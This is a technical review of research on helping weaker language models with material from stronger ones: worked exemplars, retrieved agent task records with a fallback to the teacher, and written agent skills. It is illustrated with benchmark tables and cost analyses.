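| R1-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| R1-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

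Most of the gain seems to come from the extra computation. On AIME, voting over three attempts raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points and I2S raised it by 5.1, a difference of less than one problem. On GPQA, both methods gained about 1 point. Voting over 32 attempts beat I2S+ for all three students on AIME, but I2S+ did better for two of the three on GPQA.

Two methods that have the student retry without exemplars were also competitive. In Self-Refine, the student criticises and revises its own solution. In Progressive-Hint Prompting, it sees its earlier answers and tries again, up to three times. Both beat I2S on GPQA for every student, although Wang and colleagues counted the best round of Progressive-Hint Prompting, which favours that method. I2S+ beat both methods on both tests, but it also includes self-revision, so R1's solution can't account for all of its lead.

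Counting calls is only a rough way to match compute. Each call in a vote produces a whole solution, while the comparison and notes in I2S may be much shorter, but I2S's input includes R1's long solution. A better control would run the same three steps with an unrelated exemplar, or ask for useful strategies without showing any exemplar. Wang and colleagues published no voting scores for GPT-4.1, so it is unclear how much of that model's 14-point gain a few extra attempts would have produced.

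On 500 general questions, R1-14B's score rose from 57.7% to 66.6% with I2S and 68.4% with I2S+. The other two students' scores changed by about 2 points or less. GPT-4.1 both wrote the reference answers and graded the responses, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1 and not necessarily correctness.

With I2S, all three students did at least as well as in a single unaided attempt, so it avoids the losses that the full solutions caused. But voting is a simpler way to raise a reasoning model's accuracy, and it needs no teacher.

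### A solution to the same question

Armandpour and colleagues at Apple report gains of up to 35 points from putting one worked solution in a student model's prompt. The gains were this large because each solution answered the same question the student was asked. The prompt introduced the solution with the words "This is a correct response to the question". A student could therefore score well by copying the final answer, which it couldn't do with exemplars about other questions.

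Armandpour and colleagues were studying on-policy distillation, a training method in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher guides it token by token. The teacher can be a copy of the student with a correct solution in its prompt, so they tested how much different solutions improved that copy.

The student models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, were tested on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text). The tests included only questions that the student and the much larger Qwen3-32B had each solved at least once in up to 60 attempts. The table shows percent accuracy over 32 attempts per question.

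| Solution in the prompt | 0.6B, MMLU | 1.7B, MMLU | 0.6B, BoolQ | 1.7B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 85.2 | 78.5 | 88.9 |
| Student's own, correct | 98.6 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-32B's, correct | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Student's own, one correct and one wrong | 68.2 | 94.0 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| The same pair, summarised | 91.5 | 98.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |

With a correct solution in the prompt, models scored close to 100% almost regardless of which model had written it, so these scores are weak evidence on whether a stronger teacher explains better. A difference could show more easily on the hardest questions. On the 16 hardest BoolQ questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.6% with its own correct solutions and 85.9% with Qwen3-32B's. But on the 50 hardest MMLU questions, Qwen3-0.6B scored slightly higher with its own, 97.4% compared with 96.0%.

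Adding a wrong solution lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 30 points on MMLU and 21 on BoolQ. On BoolQ, both students scored slightly lower than with no solution at all. This happened even though the prompt told the student not to imitate the wrong solution and labelled each one as correct or wrong, which is enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The order of the solutions may have contributed. The published prompt puts the wrong solution second, just before the student starts to write, and the earlier experiment with corrupted reasoning found that models tend to follow the last answer they read. Length probably mattered too, since the label is closer to the answer it describes in a short text. When Qwen3-32B had shortened both solutions to their key steps and answers, the wrong one lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU score by only 5 points and Qwen3-1.7B's by only 1.

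These figures don't show how much a wrong exemplar would hurt in ordinary in-context teaching, where the exemplar is a different question from the one the model must answer. The NoRa results are a better guide to that.

Armandpour and colleagues found that wrong solutions may be useful in training. They measured whether the teacher's guidance pushed the student towards words that led to right answers more often. On the two harder of four AIME problems, the guidance was best when the teacher's prompt contained both a correct solution and a wrong one. They suggest that seeing a common mistake helps on difficult problems. Two problems are too few to establish this, and better guidance in training doesn't imply that the prompt itself would improve accuracy.

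The two papers' results look like opposites, but both could come from a small student model copying heavily from its prompt. Such a model will do very well when the prompt contains the answer to its question, and badly when the prompt contains the answer to a similar question.

### What model developers advise

DeepSeek tested R1 itself without examples, because it was concerned that few-shot prompts could lower the scores of reasoning models. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has to meet complex requirements. Any examples should match the instructions closely, since a mismatch can make results worse. OpenAI also advises against telling these models to "think step by step", because they do so anyway.

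That guide now appears under the heading "Legacy APIs". OpenAI's 2026 guide *Prompt engineering* still recommends varied examples for steering a model towards a new task, and notes that reasoning models may need different prompts from other models. *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers OpenAI's newest models, suggests prompts for writing style, coding and finishing long tasks, but gives no advice on worked examples.

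Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, is more favourable to examples. It advises developers to present each one as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. Claude then tends to approach similar problems the same way in its own reasoning. But the guide also recommends general instructions over detailed steps, because Claude's reasoning is often better than a plan a person would write.

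In 2025, Anthropic said that examples could include sample reasoning inside special tags, but warned that Claude might do better if it thought in its own way. The newer format leaves out the long reasoning and keeps the method, much like the notes in I2S.

*Prompt design strategies*, the guide for Google's Gemini models, makes the strongest recommendation, advising developers to "always include few-shot examples" in prompts. The guide isn't specific to reasoning models, and it warns that too many examples can make the model follow them too closely. It also recommends showing a pattern to follow instead of one to avoid, which is consistent with the harm caused by the labelled wrong solutions.

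None of these guides includes test results for its advice on examples, but the companies disagree less than they seem to. Google recommends examples mainly for controlling an answer's format, wording and scope, and OpenAI's exception for complex output addresses the same need. Wang and colleagues tested whether R1's solutions help a model solve hard problems that require only a simple answer format. A reasoning model often doesn't need that help, but it can't guess a company's preferred format or the quirks of unfamiliar software. This is one reason examples may still help agents, as the next section discusses.

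## Claude's task records used to guide a cheaper agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Much of what it needs to know is specific to its environment, such as which commands a program accepts. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the teacher and completed a few hundred tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model, then did new tasks with excerpts from Claude's records in its prompt. Both models are from 2025 and have since been superseded.

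The researchers used two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, with tasks such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. The agent types commands like "go to cabinet 2" and sees only what is at its current location, so it has to search. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, including email, contacts and a calendar. The agent writes Python code to operate them, and automated tests check the outcome. Claude's records came from 500 training tasks in ALFWorld and 147 in AppWorld, and the researchers tested the student on 134 and 168 other tasks, respectively.

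### Storing and finding the records

For each training task, the system stores the goal g, Claude's plan p and every step Claude took. A step has three parts: an observation o, Claude's reasoning r and an action a. A record with n steps is therefore

τ = (g, p, (o₁, r₁, a₁), …, (oₙ, rₙ, aₙ))

This is a very long exemplar, and Claude wrote its reasoning while solving the task, without seeing a solution. The student's prompt describes the examples as successful episodes, but some may come from failed attempts, because the AppWorld store has 147 records from 147 tasks and Claude solved only 83% of the test tasks.

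A small program called an embedding model turns the goal, the plan and each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The student then uses the store in three stages:

1. Before acting, it gets the plans from the records with the most similar goals, and writes a plan of its own.
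2. At every step, the system searches the store again for the moments most like the student's present situation.
3. It puts a window of about three to five steps around each of these moments into the prompt. The default is six windows for ALFWorld and three for AppWorld.

The score in the second stage is an average of three similarities:

⅓ [cos(goals) + cos(plans) + cos(reasoning)]

The paper defines the last term inconsistently. Its equations use the student's current reasoning, which the student hasn't written yet when the search runs, but its pseudocode uses the latest observation.

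Because the student searches at every step, it can get different help after finding the spray bottle than it got while looking for it. This made the student cheaper to run, since it no longer had to reread long stretches of irrelevant steps, but hardly changed its accuracy. When it got whole records once, at the start, it succeeded just as often on ALFWorld (87%) and almost as often on AppWorld (54% instead of 55%).

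### When the teacher takes over

Records don't help with every step, so the system also has a fallback rule. The student samples three actions from the same prompt. If all three are identical, the system carries out the first one, and if they differ, Claude chooses the action instead. With C for the retrieved excerpts, S for the student and T for the teacher:

a⁽¹⁾, a⁽²⁾, a⁽³⁾ ~ S(a | g, p, o, C)

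action = a⁽¹⁾ if a⁽¹⁾ = a⁽²⁾ = a⁽³⁾, otherwise a sample from T(a | g, p, o)

The student takes over again at the next step. In AppWorld, different code can do the same thing, so GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether the three versions are equivalent.

The rule for the teacher doesn't include the records (C), so Claude acts without them. An appendix implies that Claude does get them, but the token counts support the rule. On ALFWorld, Claude read about 1,500 tokens each time it stepped in, roughly what it read per step when working alone. A student prompt with records had about 5,000.

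### Success rates

The table shows the percentage of test tasks each set-up completed and its cost as a percentage of the cost of using Claude alone. Llama-3.3-70B was a second student.

| Set-up | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | AppWorld success | AppWorld cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 89 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 18 | 31 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with records | 87 | 43 | 55 | 15 |
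| GPT-4.1-mini with records and fallback | 96 | 41 | 66 | 29 |
| Llama alone | 50 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama with records | 87 | 14 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama with records and fallback | 93 | 21 | 44 | 19 |

The records account for most of the improvement. On ALFWorld, they brought both students almost to Claude's level. The fallback to Claude added another 9 points for GPT-4.1-mini, even though Claude chose only 3.9% of the actions, or about two actions in every five episodes. On AppWorld, Claude chose 22% of the actions, but the combined system still solved far fewer tasks than Claude alone.

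On ALFWorld, the student did better than its teacher, Claude, only when Claude had no examples. The lead was nine or ten tasks out of 134, and the appendix gives the full system's success rate as 94%, not 96%. Claude also reached 94% when it got the same excerpts from its own records.

Disagreement identifies steps where help is useful. Without Claude's task records, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 63% of ALFWorld tasks when Claude took over at steps with disagreement, about 10% of all steps. Calling Claude at random gave almost the same success rate, 64%, but used Claude for 20% of the calls.

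The cheap model with records was better value than a mid-priced model. GPT-4.1, a larger model from the student's family, solved 51% of AppWorld tasks on its own at 56% of Claude's cost. Fine-tuning was competitive on ALFWorld, where a trained GPT-4o-mini reached 94%, but the researchers couldn't get it to work on AppWorld. OpenAI's service failed on their training data, and Llama solved none of the tasks after training. These failures suggest that fine-tuning can take a lot of effort, but they are weak evidence of what a team with more time could achieve.

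### Harder tasks

AppWorld's creators rated each task by how much planning and reasoning it needs. The next table gives percent success at each level.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude | GPT-4.1-mini with records and fallback | GPT-4.1-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 96 | 91 | 51 |
| 2 | 48 | 85 | 70 | 29 |
| 3 | 63 | 71 | 43 | 6 |

The system added about 40 points to the student's own score at every difficulty level. That was nearly enough to match Claude on the easiest tasks, but it left a 28-point gap on the hardest. If the fallback had called Claude whenever the student was about to make a mistake, the gap should have been much smaller.

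Sending every level-3 task straight to Claude raised overall success to 78%, at 71% of Claude's cost. This requires knowing in advance which tasks are hard. Real workloads rarely have difficulty labels, although people may know that one type of request usually causes trouble.

### What the records cost and when they pay for themselves

An ALFWorld episode cost $0.059 with Claude and $0.024 with the full system, at the prices of October 2025. The 500 demonstrations cost

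500 × $0.059 = $29.50

and each later episode saved $0.035. The number of episodes needed to recover the initial cost is

N* = cost of demonstrations / saving per episode = 29.50 / 0.035 ≈ 843

On AppWorld, 147 demonstrations at $0.59 cost $86.73. Each later episode saved $0.42, so the system repaid this after about 207 episodes.

These figures include the demonstrations as an added expense. But if Claude does the first 500 tasks in a batch job of 100,000, those tasks needed doing anyway and Claude would have cost the same for them without the student. The demonstrations therefore add no expense, and the savings begin with task 501.

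For AppWorld, however, the calculation leaves out the cost of fixing failed tasks. Per 100 tasks, the system saves $42 but fails about 17 more than Claude does. Using Claude for everything is therefore cheaper if fixing a failed task costs more than about $2.50, which is a few minutes of a person's time. On ALFWorld, the system fails no more often than Claude, so it doesn't add this cost.

Most of the running cost comes from input tokens. GPT-4.1-mini's price per input token was less than a seventh of Claude's, but with records it processed almost four times as many per ALFWorld episode, about 62,000 compared with 16,000. As a result, the student still cost 43% as much as the teacher. The records more than tripled the length of the prompt at each step, but they also shortened the average episode from 27 steps to 12, which kept the cost from being even higher.

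The fallback adds little input, because the three samples share one prompt and only the output triples. It lowered the cost slightly on ALFWorld by shortening episodes further. On AppWorld, Claude's occasional actions made up over a third of the system's cost.

The calculations ignore prompt caching, a discount that many companies give when a prompt begins with text they have just processed. Searching at every step puts different excerpts near the start of each prompt, which prevents much of the discount, while whole records retrieved once would stay the same throughout an episode. Claude working alone would also benefit, since each of its prompts largely repeats the one before. With caching, the savings relative to Claude may therefore be smaller than the published ones, and retrieving once may be cheaper than searching at every step.

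### Diminishing returns from more examples

On ALFWorld without the fallback, one excerpt per step gave 75% success, two gave 81% and four gave 86%. The rate stayed between 86% and 88% with six to ten excerpts. Going from one excerpt to four added about 10 points for an extra 12% of Claude's cost, while going from four to ten added 1.5 points for an extra 26%, which is about 15 times as much per point.

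AppWorld's results were less regular. Success rose from 49% with one excerpt to 57% with five, but fluctuated between 52% and 57% with three to seven excerpts. Five points is about eight tasks here, so these fluctuations may be noise.

Money is better spent on a larger store than on a longer prompt, because the store is paid for only once. With 100 of Claude's ALFWorld records, the student reached 84%. The remaining 400 records cost $23.60 and added 3 or 4 percentage points. As the store grew from 20 records to 500, the student's cost per episode also fell from 58% to 43% of Claude's, because closer matches helped it finish in fewer steps.

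### Why the student still failed

The researchers examined 53 AppWorld tasks that Claude solved and the student didn't. A language model judge read the attempts and attributed 48 of the failures to the examples. In 33 of these, the examples didn't show something the task required.

A coverage gap can occur because the store contains no suitable record or because the search didn't find one that was there. More demonstrations would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. AppWorld's store was small, and the researchers had already used every available training task.

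The judge's figures need some caution. When an agent fails, a judge can nearly always name something that the examples could have shown but didn't, and the same may be true of many tasks on which the agent succeeds. A stronger test would be to add the missing demonstration and run the task again. Coverage also can't be the whole explanation, since Claude solved these tasks without examples because it already knew or could work out what the records lacked, and the student couldn't.

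Some gaps would remain however many tasks the teacher completed, because a competent teacher doesn't show how to avoid mistakes it never makes. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), which used much newer models, GPT-6-Astra controlled a simulated robot and wrote notes on what it had learned, and other models then read them. The notes more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate. But GPT-6-Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object before lifting it, so it never wrote this down, and the weaker models didn't pick up the habit. Claude's records include its actions, so a student could copy a habit that Claude never mentioned, but the records wouldn't teach it how to recover from an error Claude never made.

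### Errors that all three samples share

The fallback depends on the student's samples disagreeing when its answer is wrong. It therefore has the same weakness as majority voting with noisy exemplars, because a mistake in a retrieved record can lead all three samples to the same wrong answer.

If the record makes the student choose a particular wrong action with probability q, all three samples choose it with probability q³, and the system doesn't fall back to Claude. When q is 0.5, the error gets through only 12.5% of the time. If a more persuasive record raises q to 0.95, it gets through 86% of the time. The experiments also ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely output and so pushes q closer to 1.

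Even without a bad record, agreement between samples is weak evidence that a step is correct. GPT-4.1-mini failed 82% of ALFWorld tasks when working alone, yet without records its three samples agreed at about 90% of steps. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors that vary between samples become rarer in larger models, but errors repeated in every sample don't. All four types of detection method it tested had difficulty with the repeated errors. Because different models often repeat different errors, it proposes checking for them with internal signals from a second model.

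A second model would give less protection against a faulty record if it read that record too. A simple alternative is to give each of the three samples different excerpts. A mistake in one record would then affect only one sample, and the resulting disagreement would trigger a call to Claude. This would require three separate prompts and roughly triple the cost of reading, and it wouldn't help if Claude had made the same mistake in many records.

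Agents copy records closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents a growing store of their own past work. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors. An agent that answered questions about hospital records got 16.9% right with a fixed store of 100 correct examples. Adding every new attempt to the store lowered this to 13.0%, while adding only attempts with the right answer raised it to 38.9%. The agent got 31.4% right when a language model decided which attempts to keep. A driving agent showed the same pattern, except that the language model's selection hurt performance.

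Claude's store doesn't grow during use, so a mistake in it can't multiply as it did for these agents. But the results are a good reason to remove failed attempts before giving records to a student.

Successful attempts can be harmful too, if the agent made a bad decision and recovered from it. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers offers a way to find them. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, scored each record by how things went when an agent used it:

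Q = Σ sᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is how many times it retrieved the record during that task. A record retrieved four times during one success and once during each of two failures scores 4/6, or 0.67. A helpful record retrieved mainly for hard tasks would get an unfairly low score, but comparing only records of the same training task and keeping the best one reduced this problem.

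### Reasoning or facts about the environment

Claude's records could help the student by showing it how to reason about a task, for instance by dividing it into parts. They could also help by supplying facts about the environment, such as where spray bottles tend to be, how to phrase a command or what information an app requires. *Inference-Time Distillation* presents the stored reasoning as a way for the student to learn why Claude acted as it did. However, its experiments vary only the number of excerpts, their length and the size of the store. None removes the reasoning while keeping the actions, so they can't directly separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the facts.

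The indirect evidence from ALFWorld mostly suggests that the records helped by supplying facts rather than by teaching reasoning. Claude's success rate rose from 89% to 94% when it read its own records, which are unlikely to have taught it a better way of reasoning. The rise is only about seven tasks, so chance could explain it. The two students started at 18% and 50%, and both reached 87%. If the records had mainly taught reasoning, the more capable student would probably have stayed ahead. More likely, both lacked the same knowledge of how the game works.

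If facts are what matters, a student's own successful records should help too, and Sarukkai and colleagues found that they did. GPT-4o-mini, an older model than GPT-4.1-mini, started with a few human examples and succeeded on 73% of ALFWorld tasks. Without help from a stronger model, it reached 89% after collecting its own successful attempts, and 93% when the best of them were selected. The models and starting points differ too much to say whether Claude's records are better than self-written ones, and *Inference-Time Distillation* doesn't include that comparison. A stronger teacher has the clear advantage of collecting records faster, because it succeeds more often. GPT-4.1-mini alone would have produced only about 90 successes from 500 ALFWorld tasks, at least before it began to learn from them.

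Knowledge can also pass from a weaker agent to a stronger one. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had two models write rules after handling simulated bank customers, then let each model use the other's rules. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with rules from Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with rules from Mistral. Claude probably didn't need Mistral's reasoning, but it could use what Mistral had found out about the bank. The result is weaker than it seems. The models had seen the correct actions after each failure, and the test reused the tasks from which they wrote the rules, so some rules may have amounted to stored answers. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

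In an older experiment, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati removed the reasoning more directly. They replaced the thoughts in two ALFWorld examples with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task (*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, 2024).

| Model | Original thoughts | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 41.0 |
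| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 30.0 |

The numbers are success rates in percent. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, and the results for the three OpenAI models fit that conclusion. But the success rate of Claude Opus, the best of the four models with the original examples, fell by almost half. Success also fell sharply when the examples came from a different kind of task, even though all the tasks in the game use much the same actions. This is consistent with the later work, where retrieving closely matching examples helped.

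Unlike the agent's tasks, a maths problem has no unfamiliar environment to learn about. In *MemCollab* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% on problems from MATH without notes and 50.6% with notes drawn only from a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts. Notes that compared the two models' attempts raised the score to 67.0%, so the smaller model could benefit from written guidance, but not from the stronger model's experience alone.

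Agents probably need both facts and reasoning on AppWorld. The records doubled GPT-4.1-mini's success rate and nearly tripled Llama's, but the two students didn't end up level with each other, as they had on ALFWorld, and the full system fell furthest behind Claude on the tasks that needed the most planning. Giving a student the same excerpts with the reasoning deleted would test this. If its success rate hardly changed, developers could shorten their prompts and pay less. If its success rate fell mainly on the hardest tasks, that would be good evidence that the student learns from Claude's reasoning as well as its actions.

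Facts about one environment can also be wrong in another. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that got a record from a different kind of task, copied its commands exactly and caused errors because they didn't suit the new program. General advice drawn from past work, to inspect the data-loading code before doing anything else, led to success. This is one argument for giving weaker agents written procedures instead of raw records.

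## Written procedures from strong agents used by weak ones

An agent skill is a written procedure for one type of task, such as editing spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill and loads the other contents when it needs them.

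A skill gives the general procedure directly, unlike an exemplar. An exemplar might contain the formula that added up the sales in cells B2 to B9 of one workbook, while a skill would explain how to find the right range in any workbook and how to check the total.

Curated skills raised performance by an average of 16.6 percentage points in *SkillsBench* (2026), which tested them on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of models and agent software. But the survey *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same benchmark, skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, and skills the models wrote for themselves lowered average performance by 1.3 points. In *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model-written skill did better than three demonstrations for every model on both sets of tasks tested. Three demonstrations are far fewer, though, than the hundreds of task records that GPT-4.1-mini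 could search.

According to the standard's website, developers can build a skill once and use it with any compatible agent. But Anthropic advises skill authors to test a skill with every model that will use it, because one that works perfectly for the powerful Opus "might need more detail for Haiku", a cheaper model.

### Steps that a strong model fills in

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Skill Transfer* that weak models need more detail because they skip steps that a skill leaves out, while strong models silently supply them. An author who tests a skill only on a strong model would not notice the missing steps.

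In one example, GPT-4.1-mini used Anthropic's spreadsheet skill to rebuild a worksheet with fixed totals. It saved the workbook, ran the skill's recalculation script, got a report of zero errors and stopped. But the script had also reported zero formulas, so there was nothing for the script to check. On similar tasks, the stronger GPT-5.4 usually reopened the saved file and looked at the cells it had changed.

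A general reminder did not fix this. After an edit to the skill made recalculation routine, GPT-4.1-mini still failed seven training tasks on which it hadn't checked the results properly. In one it confirmed only that the file existed, in another it read the wrong row, and in a third it ran a check that printed nothing and then reported success. The next edit, which was much more specific, required the agent to reopen the file, check the cells named in the task and several edited rows, and confirm that a row it should have left alone had not changed.

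### How Skill Transfer adapts a skill

The method needs a strong agent, a weak agent and a skill that already works for the strong one:

1. The strong agent attempts 20 training tasks, up to five times each. The method keeps the tasks it solves.
2. The weak agent attempts the same tasks with the current version of the skill.
3. A language model turns both agents' runs into lists of steps. Each step gets one of six roles, such as "execute" or "validate", and a more specific name.
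4. A diagnosing model looks for steps that the weak agent left out, did badly, did in a different order or wrongly added, and for skills it failed to load. It then groups the problems that recur across tasks.
5. An editing model changes the skill to address them.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to six times, and the version with the best results on 30 validation tasks becomes the final skill. In the GPT experiments, GPT-5.4 was the strong agent and also carried out steps 3 to 5. It wrote the corrections but not the original skills.

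To measure how much two runs differ, Lan and colleagues use graph edit distance, the cost of the cheapest way to line up their steps. Two steps with the same role and name cost nothing. A pair costs 0.5 if only the names differ, 0.75 if only the roles differ and 1 if both do. A step without a partner also costs 1. With m and n steps in the two runs, the score is

D = lowest total cost / (m + n)

Suppose the strong agent loads the skill, edits the workbook, recalculates, reopens the file to check it and delivers it. If the weak agent does the same without the check, one of the nine steps across the two runs is unmatched, so D = 1/9, or 0.11. Two runs of equal length can't score above 0.5, because pairing two completely different steps adds only 1 to the total. A score of 0.28 is therefore a larger difference than it may seem.

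### Results on three benchmarks

The tests used 200 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, which contains real requests from online forums; 70 from OfficeQA, which has questions about figures in old US Treasury bulletins; and 150 from DABench, which has questions about data files. The original skills were Anthropic's for SpreadsheetBench and public third-party ones for the other two. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, with the strong agent's results in the last column. The strong agent was GPT-5.4 for the GPT models and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen models.

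| Benchmark | Weak agent | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer | Strong agent, original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
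| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| DABench | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| DABench | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

The original skills helped the strong agents on every benchmark but made the weak agent worse in six of eight cases. Qwen3.5-2B lost more than half of its successes.

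The adapted skills beat the originals by 4.7 to 23 points. However, a harmful skill is a weak baseline, since a developer could leave it out. Compared with no skill, the adapted version gained 33 points in one case and only 1.5 to 8.7 in the other seven, where the smallest gain amounts to one OfficeQA question.

EvoSkill, a competing method, edits a skill using only the weak agent's own failures. Skill Transfer scored 5 points higher on average, which suggests that the strong agent's runs contain useful information, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

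The adapted spreadsheet skill also raised scores on 250 questions about tables from another dataset. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 75.6% to 77.6%. Lan and colleagues give no scores without a skill for this test, so the original skill may have lowered the models' scores here as well.

### Are omitted steps the cause?

The spreadsheet example shows that omitted checks are a real problem, but other results suggest that they only partly explain the harm. In four of the six cases where the original skill did harm, it made the weak agent's runs more like the strong agent's. With GPT-5.4-mini on spreadsheets, the distance between the two agents' runs fell from 0.227 to 0.111, while the pass rate fell by 8.5 points. Some of the drop in distance may come from loading the skill, which itself counts as a step, but going through similar steps clearly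 wasn't enough to improve the pass rate.

The edits to the spreadsheet skill suggest a second cause. The original required agents to always write formulas, never fixed values, while the adapted version allows fixed values when the task asks for them. A strong model can probably tell when such a rule doesn't apply, but a weak one may follow it anyway. It would then fail because it followed the instructions too strictly, not because they lacked steps. This is an inference, since nobody tested the edits separately.

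Many other additions are narrow advice, such as how to add up codes made of a letter and a number. They may help simply because they contain knowledge about this kind of task. That would explain why GPT-5.4 improved from 67.5% to 81.3% with the skill adapted for GPT-5.4-mini, a larger gain than GPT-5.4-mini's 12 points over the original skill. Lan and colleagues' explanation is that even a strong model performs the implicit steps inconsistently. Both explanations could be true. A direct test would add only the omitted steps to the original skill.

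Some failures also come from the weaker model's lack of ability, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge is hard to fix with better instructions. GPT-4.1-mini passed only 18.6% of OfficeQA tasks even with the adapted skill.

### Which models write useful skills

In most other experiments, a model wrote the skill from scratch using records of earlier attempts. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied answer positions) had models practise on training tasks, keep notes on recurring problems and write skills from them. The researchers then gave skills written by three models to other models. The table shows percentage scores on two of the five benchmarks, one on spreadsheets and one on advanced mathematics. "4B" and "27B" are Qwen models, and "Gemini" is Gemini-3.5-Flash.

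| Model using the skill | Spreadsheets: none | 4B's skill | 27B's skill | Gemini's skill | Maths: none | 4B's skill | 27B's skill | Gemini's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 28.2 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 | 33.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 |
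| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 33.9 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 | 33.0 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 72.6 |

The smallest model's skill was often as good as the others in maths, but in spreadsheets it cut Gemini's score by almost two-thirds. Tang and colleagues examined the failed attempts and found that the 4B model had written workarounds for its own weaknesses into the skill, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. These stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts, and extra checks used up its limited turns.

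Skills written by stronger models were less likely to hurt performance. Across all five benchmarks, a model used a skill from a stronger model, meaning one with a higher average score without skills, in 26 cases. It did better than with no skill in 25 of them, but better than with a skill it had written itself in only 14, with one tie. As in the medical experiments, a student's own material was often about as good as a stronger teacher's.

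Writing a skill and following it also appear to be separate abilities. On OfficeQA, the skill written by the 4B model lowered that model's own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues report that small models working through long documents tended to lose track of detailed search instructions and went back to their usual way of reading.

Ma and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 120 transfers between models. The receiving model did at least as well with the skill as without it in 70% of transfers, and gained more than 5 points in 42%. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the best skills for ALFWorld, the household game from the previous section, and GPT-5.4-Nano wrote the best ones for a set of simulated science tasks, though neither was the strongest agent on those tasks.

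*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that records from weaker models led to more transferable skills. Skills based on several models' records did best, at 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for those based on one model's. The paper proposes that a weak model's mistakes may make its experience more instructive. This would also fit the case of GPT-6-Astra, which never wrote down how to grip an object because it never got this wrong.

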